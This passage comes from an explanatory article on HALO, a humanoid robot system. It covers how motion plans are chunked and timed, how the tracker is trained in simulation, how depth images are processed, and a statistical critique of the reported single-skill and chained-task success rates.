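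The robot could also keep following the old plan and switch as soon as the new one is ready, but the two plans may conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old plan moves an arm over an obstacle and the new plan moves it under. Switching suddenly would jerk the arm, and averaging the two plans could steer it toward the obstacle. When the researchers tried averaging on real arms with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, the arms shook so much that they triggered their protective stop.

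Black and colleagues solved this with real-time chunking, which resembles filling in a missing part of a picture. The program freezes the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out while the network computes the new one, and the network fills in the rest. At each step as the network turns noise into a plan, the program measures how far the unfinished plan is from the frozen part and calculates a correction to reduce the gap.

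This works with an existing model without new training. In tests on six tasks, the arms performed as well with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay as without it. However, the corrections increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, and they push the new plan toward the old one without guaranteeing a match.

HALO uses a later version from the same company, Physical Intelligence, that shifts the work to training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) leave the beginning of each training example clean and add noise only to the rest. They mark the clean part with a flow time of 1, the value for a finished plan, and count errors only in the noisy part. The network learns to continue whatever beginning it receives, so the robot's computer doesn't have to calculate corrections.

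This reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds in tests where real robots made espresso and folded cardboard boxes, and the two versions were about equally successful. In simulated tasks, the training-time version did better when delays were longer. The choice mattered more for HALO, where the training-time version was clearly better at sitting.

In HALO, the clean beginning is always 15 frames, or half a second, and the decoder generates the other 135. To make a new plan, the program copies the next 15 frames of the current plan into the start of the new one. It copies them again after each of the 15 steps from noise to plan, so they can't change. These frames also contain information the camera image may lack, such as which leg is in front and how fast the robot is turning.

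Hu and colleagues criticize the earlier version for not guaranteeing continuity. Their method guarantees an exact match only for the 15 copied frames, so a smooth transition to the sixteenth still depends on how well the decoder has learned to continue a movement.

The training-time version is also less flexible. Black and colleagues point out that it can't use the old plan beyond the committed part, whereas the earlier version gives those later frames a gradually decreasing influence. With the training-time version, a new plan could therefore follow the old one smoothly for a moment and then switch to the other side of a table. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) describes a way to restore the gradually decreasing influence during training. HALO uses only the fixed 15 frames.

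### The timing of a plan

Motion plans have 30 frames per second, so a new plan every 333 milliseconds means one every 10 frames. The timing works out roughly as follows, if the camera takes an image at time zero:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The motion generator receives the image and the next 15 frames of the current plan. |
| 155 ms | The new plan is ready. The robot has carried out about five of the 15 frames, and the new plan continues with the same ones. |
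| 333 ms | The motion generator starts on the next plan with a new image. |
| 500 ms | The robot reaches the first frame that the decoder generated from the image at time zero. |
| 833 ms | The robot reaches the first frame from the next image. |

Each image therefore determines only about a third of a second of movement, from 500 to 833 milliseconds after the camera took it. The robot carries out 10 of the 135 frames the decoder generates, and later plans replace the others.

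If a person moves a chair, the motion plan can't respond for at least half a second, and only the tracker can react faster. The plan's delay can reach about 833 milliseconds if the chair moves just after the camera has taken an image.

A shorter committed part would reduce this delay. The model takes 155 milliseconds, or about five frames, to compute a plan, so committing to 15 frames leaves a margin of 345 milliseconds. Some margin is necessary because capturing the image and sending the plan to the other computer also take time. Hu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 15 frames. Black and colleagues varied the length of the committed part at random during training because delays on a real robot vary. Training this way would also let a program commit to fewer frames when the computer is fast enough.

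Frequent replanning causes a problem for sitting. Once the robot has turned its back to the chair, new images no longer show the seat. The old plan was based on images that showed it, but the new plan keeps only half a second of the old one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, the system has no signal that an object is still there after it leaves the camera's view.

### Two models on one GPU

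The orchestrator and the motion generator share the Mac mini's GPU. A scheduler gives priority to motion plans, which have a deadline of 333 milliseconds, and can pause the orchestrator between two layers of its network to make room for one. Hu and colleagues measured how long each model takes alone and when both are running:

| Model | Alone | With the other model running |
|---|---|---|
| Motion generator, per plan | about 152 ms | about 155 ms |
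| Orchestrator, per check on a step | about 0.72 s | about 1.46 s |

Sharing the GPU hardly affects the motion generator, but the orchestrator takes twice as long. This is better than the reverse because a late motion plan is more dangerous than a late decision about the next step. To save time, the program stores the results for the part of the prompt that never changes, so the orchestrator doesn't have to process the whole prompt each time.

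The delay is long enough for a person to notice. If the robot stops in front of the chair just after a check begins, that check uses an image taken before the robot stopped. The next check takes another 1.46 seconds, so the robot may stand for almost three seconds before it starts to sit.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The motion generator's 155-millisecond computation, run every 333 milliseconds, takes 47% of the time and leaves 53% for the orchestrator, but the scheduler is supposed to reserve at least 60% for the orchestrator. With the remaining 40%, the motion generator could produce only about 2.6 plans per second, unless some of its work happens outside the GPU. The lower rate would make the robot slightly slower to respond but wouldn't interrupt its movement, because each plan covers five seconds.

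The orchestrator can optionally use a larger model over the internet, which Hu and colleagues expect may plan better. The motion generator and tracker still run on the robot, so a lost connection wouldn't affect its balance. But every request to the orchestrator includes the current camera image, so using the larger model would mean sending pictures from inside the room to another company.

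## How the robot follows the plan without falling

A motion plan lists joint angles and pelvis positions but no forces, so a robot can't just play it back. Some plans are physically impossible, like some of the KIMODO movements that the motion generator learned from. Others are possible but slightly wrong for the room. For example, the seat may be a few centimetres from where the plan puts it. The motion tracker has to turn both kinds of plan into motor commands that keep the robot upright.

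HALO's tracker senses its surroundings while following a whole-body movement, as did the one in *Deep Whole-body Parkour* earlier in 2026. In June, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented Perceptive BFM, a controller that adapts human movements made for flat ground to uneven terrain by changing the footholds, posture and timing. Hu and colleagues' claim that general-purpose trackers lack perception is therefore too strong.

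### What the tracker receives

The tracker is a neural network that runs 50 times per second. At each step, it receives the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and the rate of turning and direction of gravity from a sensor in the pelvis. It also receives the last 0.6 seconds of these readings. Its other inputs are the next 0.1 seconds of the motion plan in detail, a longer preview of 30 frames, and the difference between the planned and actual orientation of the pelvis.

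The last input is a depth image of 48 × 84 pixels. Each pixel holds a distance d between 0.2 and 2.5 metres. The program converts each distance to log(1 + d), which gives more weight to differences close to the robot. The step from 0.3 to 0.4 metres becomes 0.074, while the step from 2.3 to 2.4 metres becomes 0.030.

The tracker receives no coordinates for the chair or the box. It also has no sensor for the robot's position in the room or its speed across the floor, so the robot can drift sideways from the plan without the tracker detecting it directly.

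### From target positions to forces

The tracker sends each joint a target position, but the joint usually doesn't reach it. A simple rule, called a PD controller, converts the target into a turning force, or torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The stiffness k_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the damping k_d acts like a brake. HALO takes its formulas for both from Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, an earlier system for following human movements:

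k_p = I ω²  and  k_d = 2 ζ I ω

Here I is the motor's effective inertia at the joint, ω is the joint's natural frequency and ζ is its damping ratio. Apple uses ω = 62.8 radians per second (10 Hz) and ζ = 2 for every joint. For example, a joint with a made-up inertia of 0.02 kg m² would have a stiffness of 0.02 × 62.8² = 79 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 2 × 2 × 0.02 × 62.8 = 5.0 newton-metre-seconds per radian.

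Suppose this joint is a knee that needs 40 newton-metres to hold the robot in a crouch. The joint is still, so all the torque has to come from the spring, and the target has to be 40 / 79 = 0.51 radians, or 29 degrees, from the actual angle. If a program sent the planned angles straight to the motors, the knee would sag by roughly that much, and the robot would sink well below the planned crouch. The tracker has to learn to set a target for a straighter knee than the plan calls for. Liao and colleagues therefore treat the targets as a way to produce torque, not as positions to reach.

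Stiffer joints would sag less, but they amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts poorly. Soft joints also help when a seat is higher than planned. If the seat stops the hypothetical knee 0.1 radians early, the spring applies only 8 newton-metres more torque than it otherwise would.

A damping ratio of 1 normally brings a joint to its target as fast as possible without overshooting. Liao and colleagues chose 2 because the formula includes the motor's inertia but not the limb's. If the limb raises the total inertia to four times the motor's, the effective damping ratio falls from 2 to 1.

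The network's commands also scale with each joint's strength. An output of 1 moves the joint's target just enough to add a quarter of that joint's maximum torque, so the same output has a comparable effect at a strong hip and a weak wrist. Apple's team then corrected the simulated joints using measurements from the physical robot.

### Experts with privileged information

Hu and colleagues report that training one network on every skill from the start, with a depth camera, doesn't work. The skills involve different contacts and are scored differently, and rendering depth images slows down the early stage, when the robot mostly falls over. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Controllers that learn many movements together tend to become cautious and "average" and fail at the hardest movements.

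Apple's team therefore trained the tracker in three phases. The practice times below are calculated from the number of simulated robots, the steps per round and the number of rounds:

| Phase | What learns | Method | Simulated robots | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate experts | PPO | 8,192 per expert | 6.2 years per expert |
| 2 | One student | DAgger | 4,096 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | The same student | Multi-critic PPO | 16,384 | 12.5 years |

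The paper's appendix describes three experts, although the main text mentions one for each skill. One expert learns walking, doors, crouching and crawling, another learns pushing, and the third learns sitting. They practise on HALO's synthetic movements and on LAFAN1, a public collection of human motion capture. Each attempt starts at a random point in a movement, and points where the expert has been failing are chosen more often.

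The experts have privileged information, which the simulator can supply but a real robot can't measure. They receive the robot's exact speed and the exact positions of 14 body parts. They also get a map of the nearby floor and furniture, made up of 187 heights spaced 10 cm apart. The heights are relative to the robot's feet, so a chair's height on the map stays the same when the robot squats.

Each expert learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that trains two networks together. The actor chooses the movements, and the critic predicts how many points the robot will collect from its current situation. The advantage is the number of points an action leads to minus the number the critic predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

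One lucky attempt could change the actor too much. The formula in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits this by maximizing the smaller of two quantities:

r × A  and  clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A

A is the advantage, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. "Clip" keeps r within Apple's range of 0.8 to 1.2. If A is 3, raising r from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the result from 3 to 3.6. Raising r further doesn't increase the result, which removes the incentive to change the action's probability by more than 20% in one update.

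### The score

At every step, the robot can earn up to six points for matching the plan, one each for the position and orientation of the pelvis, the positions and orientations of the 14 body parts, and their speeds of movement and rotation. Each point shrinks with the error. For the position of the pelvis, the formula is

score = exp(−e² / 0.3²)

where e is the error in metres. An error of 0.1 metres leaves 0.89 points, 0.3 metres leaves 0.37, and 0.6 metres leaves only 0.02. A robot that is far off course therefore gains almost nothing by improving slightly. In the first phase, the simulator ends an attempt when the pelvis is more than 0.5 metres from the plan, or a wrist or ankle more than 0.3 metres. The limit for the pelvis is 0.8 metres in the later phases, because the student can't measure its own drift.

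Matching the plan isn't enough for pushing a box. A robot could make a perfect pushing movement in the air next to the box and collect all six points. Hu and colleagues add up to two points for having the box in the right position and orientation, and multiply both by a factor that depends on the distance d between the nearer wrist and the box:

factor = exp(−(d / 0.3)²)

At 0.25 metres the factor is 0.5, and at one metre it is nearly zero. The robot earns the extra points only if the box goes where it should while a hand is near it.

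Other terms subtract points for jerky commands, slipping feet and joints near their limits. The robot also loses 0.1 points for each body part other than its hands and feet that touches something. As published, this rule covers thighs on a seat and knees on the floor during a crawl, but the penalty is so small next to the six points for matching the plan that it probably doesn't discourage sitting or crawling.

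The most specific penalty protects the knee motors. When the robot lowers itself, its knees act as brakes, and the motors have to absorb the energy. Wang and colleagues introduced a penalty for this in *OmniXtreme* because hard braking can overheat a motor or trip its protection against excess current, which is dangerous in the middle of a squat. In HALO, braking at up to 150 watts is free. Above that, each knee costs

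10 × (braking power − 150)² / 500²

A knee that resists with 60 newton-metres while bending at 5 radians per second brakes at 300 watts. The penalty for this is 0.9 points, nearly as much as losing one of the six tracking points. At 200 watts the penalty is only 0.1. The robot can still sit down, but dropping onto the chair and catching itself at the last moment brings a large penalty.

### One student with real sensors

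The experts can't run on the physical robot because they need a height map and exact positions, which it doesn't have. In the second phase, the team trains one student network to reproduce the experts' outputs using only onboard sensors, a process called distillation. Each simulated robot practises one skill, and training reduces the squared difference between the student's output and that of the expert for that skill.

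The simplest way to do this would be to train the student on recordings of the experts at work, but those recordings would contain only situations that an expert gets into. A student that makes a small mistake ends up in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a student makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of the expert's path, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. Ten seconds of HALO's movement is 500 steps. With a mistake probability of one in 10,000 per step, the student would average 0.05 mistakes on the expert's path, but up to 25 on its own.

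DAgger addresses this by letting the student control the robot during training. The expert then provides the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, so the student learns how to recover from its own mistakes. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, if the expert can recover from those situations.

HALO's students control the robot in 80% of the practice runs and the experts in the other 20%. Ross and colleagues also sometimes let the expert take over, since an untrained student mostly reaches situations that won't matter later. Their guarantee holds only if the expert's share shrinks toward zero, but Hu and colleagues give a single ratio. The guarantee also relies on counting mistakes, which doesn't suit joint targets because they are never exactly right. It is therefore more useful for explaining why the method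 works than for predicting how well HALO's tracker will perform.

A team from Amazon and several universities had already used this approach on a G1 in *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026). They trained expert policies with height maps on slopes, stairs and stepping stones, then distilled them into one network that uses depth cameras. They found that DAgger alone worked better than DAgger and reinforcement learning at the same time. HALO uses both, but one after the other.

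Even after distillation, the student can't always match the expert, because two situations can produce the same input for the student but different inputs for the expert, for instance if a seat behind the robot is slightly higher in one of them. The student can't produce two different actions from the same input, so it learns one in between the expert's.

### A critic for each family of skills

In the third phase, the student trains with reinforcement learning using its depth camera, so it can find movements that suit its own sensors instead of copying an expert with better sensors. All the skills share one actor, so scoring is a problem again.

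A robot that follows its plan perfectly earns six points per step when walking and up to eight when pushing. Future points count 1% less for every step of delay, so perfect performance adds up to about 600 points for walking and up to 800 for pushing. If a single critic predicted 700 for both, every action in a good push would look better than expected and every action in a good walk would look worse.

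HALO has a separate critic for each family of skills because the same physical situation can have different expected scores depending on the skill, as Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillX*, a paper on humanoid football. A shared critic would probably learn some of these differences. Each separate critic starts as a copy of the corresponding expert's critic and learns only from its own family's skills. The critics can use privileged information because the robot doesn't need them after training.

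The program then normalizes the advantages within each family:

normalized advantage = (A − mean) / standard deviation

If pushing produces advantages of +20 and −20 and walking produces +2 and −2, normalization turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Without it, the pushing examples would influence the shared actor ten times as strongly, and the robot might get better at pushing while getting worse at walking. The drawback is that once a skill is nearly perfect, its remaining advantages are mostly due to chance, and normalization enlarges them.

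Earlier papers had already normalized by task or by type of reward. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) normalized separately for the pushing and gliding phases of a skateboarding robot, and *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) did the same for the arm and leg rewards of a single robot.

Hu and colleagues don't report a test with a shared critic, so the best evidence comes from *SkillX*. A simulated robot dribbled and then scored in 88.0% of attempts with separate critics and 82.5% without them. On a longer sequence that began with trapping the ball, the rates were 81.7% and 65.0%. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per method, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, football skills may conflict with one another more than HALO's do.

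### Varying the simulated world

The tracker's training also uses domain randomization. Apple's team varies these properties from one simulated robot to the next:

| Property | Phases 1 and 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction of the floor | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 5 to 25 ms | 15 to 40 ms |
| Joint stiffness | as measured | 85 to 115% |
| Maximum torque | as measured | 80 to 105% |
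| Floor surface | rigid | soft to firm |
| Sudden pushes | up to 0.5 m/s | up to 0.5 m/s |

The ranges are narrow at first so that the experts can learn precise movements. Wang and colleagues also started with narrow ranges in *OmniXtreme*, because too much randomness early on made their controllers less accurate. The soft floors prepare the robot for carpet.

The depth images vary too. The simulator delays them by one to three frames, removes 3% of the pixels, adds errors that grow with distance, and sometimes blocks part of the view. It also shifts the camera by up to 2.5 cm and tilts it by up to 2.5 degrees. At two metres, a 2.5-degree tilt alone moves a point by almost 9 cm, so the student can't learn to rely on the image being accurate to the centimetre.

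Two further measures come from *RPL*. The simulator hides up to 12 of the 84 columns at the edges of the image, which Zhang and colleagues found helps with obstacles of unfamiliar widths. It also includes the robot's own body in the depth image. Many simulators leave the body out, so a head camera would see through the arms during a crawl.

The published ranges don't include a seat that is higher, lower or further to one side than in the plan. The student gets some practice with such mismatches when it drifts or the simulator pushes it, but these are mostly horizontal. In the box-pushing task, the simulator adds at most 0.5 kg to the box, so a box full of books would be well outside the training range.

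### Depth from two infrared images

The depth processing in the robot's RealSense camera produces speckles, holes and shadows around objects. Apple's team cleaned up the real images to resemble the simulated ones, rather than using the common remedy of adding the same defects to the simulated images.

The camera takes two infrared images from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one, so a program can calculate the distance to a point from the size of its shift. Finding the same point in both images is hard, especially on a plain wall or a uniform cushion, so the camera normally projects a pattern of infrared dots to help. Apple's team turns the dots off and sends the raw pair of images to a learned model that runs 30 times a second on the Jetson.

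The model comes from *Lite Any Stereo* (Jing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). One network converts each image into a grid of features that describe small patches. For every patch in the left image, the program compares its features with those of patches at many shifts in the right image and scores each match. Further layers compare these scores with those of neighbouring patches, which helps where one patch alone is ambiguous. The final shift is an average of all the candidate shifts, weighted by their scores.

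Jing and colleagues trained the model on 1.8 million synthetic image pairs with known distances, then on half a million real pairs labeled by a larger, slower model. About two thirds of the real pairs came from datasets of only outdoor scenes. HALO uses the model on infrared images of rooms, so the model must work well on a rather different kind of picture.

The program reduces the result to 48 × 84 pixels by averaging the valid distances in each cell. A cell with no valid distances gets the maximum distance of 2.5 metres. This prevents gaps from distorting the distance of nearby obstacles, but the tracker then treats an object the model misses completely as open space.

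### What the tracker doesn't know

Depth images help less at the end of a sit than in other movements, because the seat is out of the depth camera's view and the tracker's record of the last 0.6 seconds doesn't include earlier images. The tracker has to detect the seat from the robot's joints, for example when a knee stops bending sooner than the tracker's commands would suggest. Even so, removing depth images made sitting less reliable in Apple's simulated tests.

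A more general weakness, according to Hu and colleagues, is that the tracker follows the plan "without knowing what the plan is for". It receives the intended movement of the body but not the intended result. If a box slides off to the left during a push, the plan contains no information that the box should have gone straight ahead. If the plan would seat the robot half beside the chair, the tracker still gets most of its points in training for staying close to the plan.

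The tracker may have learned some of this indirectly. During training, a plan with both arms forward and a box in the depth image coincided with extra points for moving the box, so the student could learn to correct a push without being given its purpose. But this learning covers only the situations it practised. In other situations, the motion generator has to make the correction, which takes at least half a second and requires a view of the object. Hu and colleagues suggest sending the tracker the intended result along with the movement, such as where the box should end up.

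## Single-skill trials in simulated and real rooms

Apple's team tested each of HALO's six skills separately, with 10 trials per skill in every environment. It ran 6,000 trials in 100 simulated environments and 360 trials on the physical robot in six real ones. All the environments were new to HALO. The average success rate was 91% in both the simulated and the real environments.

The simulated trials ran in MuJoCo. The motion tracker had learned to balance in a different physics simulator, so it couldn't rely on that simulator's quirks. The trials also ran in real time, so planning delays affected the virtual robot as they do the real one.

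The held-out virtual rooms were similar to the training rooms, because the same generator made both. Success in them is weak evidence that the robot would succeed in a kitchen, for example. The door trials must have used other scenes, because the held-out rooms don't lead into a second room, but Hu and colleagues don't describe those scenes.

The paper doesn't describe the six real environments individually either. It calls them homes, but its pictures of real runs include a table outdoors, and its list of floors in the real-world evaluations includes outdoor cement, so some of the testing probably took place outside. The pictures also show the robot on two armchairs and three sofas. HALO's sitting data contain only armchairs, so the sofas are a good sign that the skill carries over to other seats, though the number of sofas in the 60 sitting trials is unknown.

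The single-skill trials on the physical robot appear to have bypassed the orchestrator, the layer that interprets ordinary language. The picture captions describe a fixed phrase going to the motion generator, and Hu and colleagues mention running the full system with the orchestrator only for tasks with several steps. The 91% therefore mainly measures the lower two layers. 第一财经 correctly specified that it applies to single tasks, since the real-world average fell to 70% when the robot had to chain skills.

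### What counts as a success

A trial fails if the robot falls, which means that its pelvis tilts by more than 60 degrees or drops below 0.30 metres for at least a second. Otherwise, the result depends on the skill:

| Skill | Criterion for success |
|---|---|
| Go to an object | The robot stops within 1 metre of the named object. |
| Sit | The robot ends seated within 0.9 metres of the chair, with its pelvis 0.35 to 0.68 metres high and its torso within 40 degrees of upright. |
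| Side-step through a door | The robot gets through without touching the door, then stands still inside the room, clear of the door's swing. |
| Crouch or crawl | The robot passes under the table without hitting it, then stands up and stops on the far side. |
| Push a box | The box moves at least 0.3 metres during the push. |

Explicit criteria like these are less common in robotics than one might expect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure, and the third called it a success.

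It isn't clear, however, that Apple's team applied the numerical limits to the physical robot. The paper's appendix lists them directly after a paragraph about measuring success in simulation. A simulator has the exact position of the box, but in a real room somebody has to measure it or judge by eye. The main text gives only a looser rule for both settings, that the robot must complete the task without falling or getting stuck. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the criteria in advance and that someone else score the trials, but Hu and colleagues don't say who scored theirs.

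Some of the criteria are also lenient. The pushing criterion doesn't specify a direction, so a box that slides sideways still counts if it moves far enough. Only the criteria for doors and tables rule out collisions, so as written, a robot that hits something on its way to the armchair still succeeds.

### The results for each skill

Hu and colleagues report the success rates as rounded percentages and don't give the counts. Each skill had 60 real trials, so each percentage matches only one whole number of successes, and the counts in this table are certain. The last column is calculated from those counts.

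| Skill | Simulated | Real | Real successes | 95% interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 98% | 92% | 55 of 60 | 82 to 96% |
| Sit | 84% | 85% | 51 of 60 | 74 to 92% |
| Side-step through a door | 91% | 93% | 56 of 60 | 84 to 97% |
| Crouch | 95% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 94 to 100% |
| Crawl | 84% | 90% | 54 of 60 | 80 to 95% |
| Push a box | 93% | 88% | 53 of 60 | 78 to 94% |
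| Average | 91% | 91% | 329 of 360 | 88 to 94% |

The two averages match partly because differences on individual skills cancel out. The real robot scored 6 points lower than the simulated one at walking to an object and 5 points lower at pushing a box, but 6 points higher at crawling and 5 points higher at crouching.

The difference between simulated and real trials is most convincing for walking to an object, where the robot failed in 2% of simulated trials and 8% of real ones. If the real failure rate were also 2%, the robot would fail five or more times in 60 trials less than 1% of the time. The perfect score for crouching is weaker evidence. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 60 times in a row about 5% of the time, and with six skills to compare, one such result isn't very surprising. The other four differences could easily be due to chance.

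These differences don't mean that simulation failed as a test. HALO's largest gap between simulated and real results is about 6 points, and far larger gaps occur in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a robot arm controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real trials of the same task.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality. The real tables and chairs were not copies of the virtual ones, so one set of trials may have been easier. For instance, the robot has to bend much further for the lowest tables in the crouching range than for the highest. If most of the real tables were near the top of that range, that could explain a better score than in simulation. To separate the two effects, the team would have to build virtual copies of some real rooms and run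 matching trials in both.

### How much chance could change the figures

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate of the true rate. If the robot repeated all 360 trials, it might succeed 320 times or 335 times. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments.

The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, which Abuelsamen recommends because it still works when a robot succeeds every time. For s successes in n trials, the two ends of the interval are

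(2s + z² ± z √(4s(1 − s/n) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 329 successes in 360 trials, this comes to (661.8 ± 21.2) / 727.7, or 88.0% to 93.9%.

The intervals for individual skills are much wider because each has only 60 trials. Sitting has the lowest success rate in real rooms and crouching the highest, and their intervals don't overlap, so crouching is very probably more reliable. The robot succeeded 56 times at going through doors and 53 times at pushing boxes, which is too close to tell which it does better.

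A perfect score is also uncertain. If crouching fails at a true rate f, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − f)⁶⁰. This is still 5% when f is 4.9%, so a failure rate of nearly one in 20 is compatible with the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of trials. The interval in the table extends slightly lower, to a 94% success rate, because it allows for error on both sides.

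Sixty trials per skill is a fairly large number for robotics. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that give a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 real trials and the most common number is 10. Nineteen papers with real-robot experiments don't give any count. The survey recommends about 100 trials for each reported rate, which keeps the margin of error within 10 percentage points. With 60 trials, the margin is at most about 12 points.

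### Six environments are a small sample

All these intervals assume that the trials are independent. HALO's are not, because each skill was tried 10 times in every environment, and trials in the same place share a floor, lighting and probably furniture. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation among the reasons why robot trials may be correlated.

Hu and colleagues report only the total for each skill, so a reader can't tell how the nine failures at sitting were distributed across the six environments. They might be spread over all six, in which case the robot is moderately reliable everywhere. They could also all come from one environment with an awkward chair, where the robot sat down once in 10 attempts, while it succeeded every time in the other five. Both patterns give an 85% success rate, but someone about to try the robot in a seventh room would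 draw very different conclusions from them.

A robot's surroundings can greatly affect its success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a controller for a pair of shirt-folding robot arms, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from a set of four starting positions. When they repeated the test from the same positions after the laboratory had been reorganized, the controller failed in all eight trials. Nobody could have predicted this from an interval calculated from the first 20 trials.

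Statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. HALO has 60 trials in each environment. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, a made-up value, the divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, so the 360 trials carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval for the average then widens from 88–94% to about 84–96%. The actual correlation could be higher or lower, and calculating it would require the results for each environment.

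More trials in the same six places would help only a little. Abuelsamen makes this point in a survey about robot hands, where a team needs to test many objects to support a claim about unfamiliar ones, because repeating trials with the same few is a poor substitute. Abuelsamen proposes at least 20 objects for a rough check and 93 for an estimate within 10 points. HALO's claim is about unfamiliar rooms, so by the same reasoning the number of places matters most.

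Apple's team could have spread the same 360 trials over 36 environments, with six environments per skill and 10 trials in each, or over 60 environments, trying each skill once in every environment. Either plan would give better evidence of how the robot would perform in another unfamiliar room, but moving the robot and arranging access would take far more time.

The results for a single environment would be imprecise anyway. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot controllers, gives a margin of error of about 19 points for 10 trials when the success rate is near 90%. By the Wilson formula, 9 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate between 60 and 98%. Publishing results for each environment would still be useful, because they would reveal a skill that failed nine times in one room and never in the others.

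### How the robot failed

The real trials include 31 failures, but the paper doesn't report how many were falls. Stopping 1.1 metres from a trash bin counts as a failure, and so does toppling over next to it. If all 31 were falls, the robot fell in about one of every 12 trials. The number of falls is probably the most important missing number, because a fall by such a heavy machine is more serious than an early stop, after which a person can easily repeat the request.

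Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person watching each trial answer a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot hit anything and whether it completed each part of the task. In their tests, a controller that had to flip a pancake and serve it succeeded in 4 of 23 trials. The answers showed that it had flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to pick it up afterwards, so the engineers knew which part to fix.

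A similar list for sitting could record whether the robot reached the chair, turned far enough, touched the seat and stayed upright. The published success rate doesn't show at which of these steps the nine failures happened. If most happened on the way to the chair, the motion generator would be the likely cause. If the robot usually turned correctly and then missed the seat, the problem would be that the chair had left its view.

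### Walking to an object is not searching for it

Spider's Web opens its article with a robot that enters an unfamiliar flat and must find the right piece of furniture before sitting down. Finding an object in an unfamiliar home is a separate and harder problem. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) defines it as starting at a random position in an unexplored environment and finding an object of a given type, such as a chair.

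The robots in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) also succeed by stopping within 1 metre of the target, such as a couch, toilet or bed. But they start at a random place in the home, so the target may be behind a wall. They have to explore, remember where they have already looked, and use knowledge such as which rooms usually contain a toilet.

HALO's training walks start with the object already in view, sometimes only 2 metres away, so the robot may have to walk just a metre to meet the criterion. Hu and colleagues don't give the starting distances for the real trials, but nothing in the paper suggests that the robot had to look for a hidden target. The choice of targets may also have helped, since the paper's gallery of real walking runs shows people, who are large and easy to see. The figure could therefore be lower than 92% for a basketball half hidden behind a sofa.

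The routes are simple too, with no stairs to climb and no door handles to grasp.

Searches tend to succeed less often. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a robot found its target in 30 of 66 real trials, or 45%. Small objects were especially hard to find, and the search for a whiteboard marker ran out of time in five of six attempts. In two other trials, the operator had to stop the robot because it was trying to walk through glass. The robot in that study had to search for its target, which HALO's trials don't require, so these results don't show that HALO is the better system.

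*IntentNav* (2026) reports 55 real search trials in 10 places with three kinds of robot, including 10 trials with a Unitree G1, a humanoid like HALO's. Most failures came from missed objects, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, and trouble in tight passages. Relatively few came from poor decisions about where to look. HALO's skill at squeezing through gaps might help with the tight passages, but to search a home, the robot would also need a record of where it had already looked, which HALO's orchestrator doesn't keep.

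## Chained tasks and why they fail more often

Apple's team tested the complete system, including the orchestrator, on three sequences of two or three skills. The team ran each sequence 10 times in each of 50 virtual environments and 10 times in one real environment, for a total of 1,500 simulated trials and 30 real ones. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step in order.

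| Sequence | Simulated | Real | 95% interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then go to an object | 71% | 100% (10 of 10) | 72 to 100% |
| Crouch, then sit | 73% | 60% (6 of 10) | 31 to 83% |
| Crouch, go to a box, push it | 64% | 50% (5 of 10) | 24 to 76% |
| Average | 69% | 70% (21 of 30) | 52 to 83% |

The simulated and real averages are nearly the same mostly by coincidence. The real robot did 29 points better than the simulated one on the door sequence, but 13 and 14 points worse on the other two.

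Ten trials per sequence can't give precise rates. The Wilson intervals for the three sequences match those listed for 10 trials in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot controllers automatically. It isn't clear that the three-step sequence is harder than crouching and sitting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation to estimate the chance that the controller with the lower score is the better one. For 5 and 6 successes out of 10, that chance is about one in three.

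The intervals also don't account for differences between rooms, which may explain the perfect score for the door sequence. If the true success rate were 71%, as in simulation, the robot would succeed 10 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the real doorway was probably easier than the average virtual one.

### Worse than the separate skills predict

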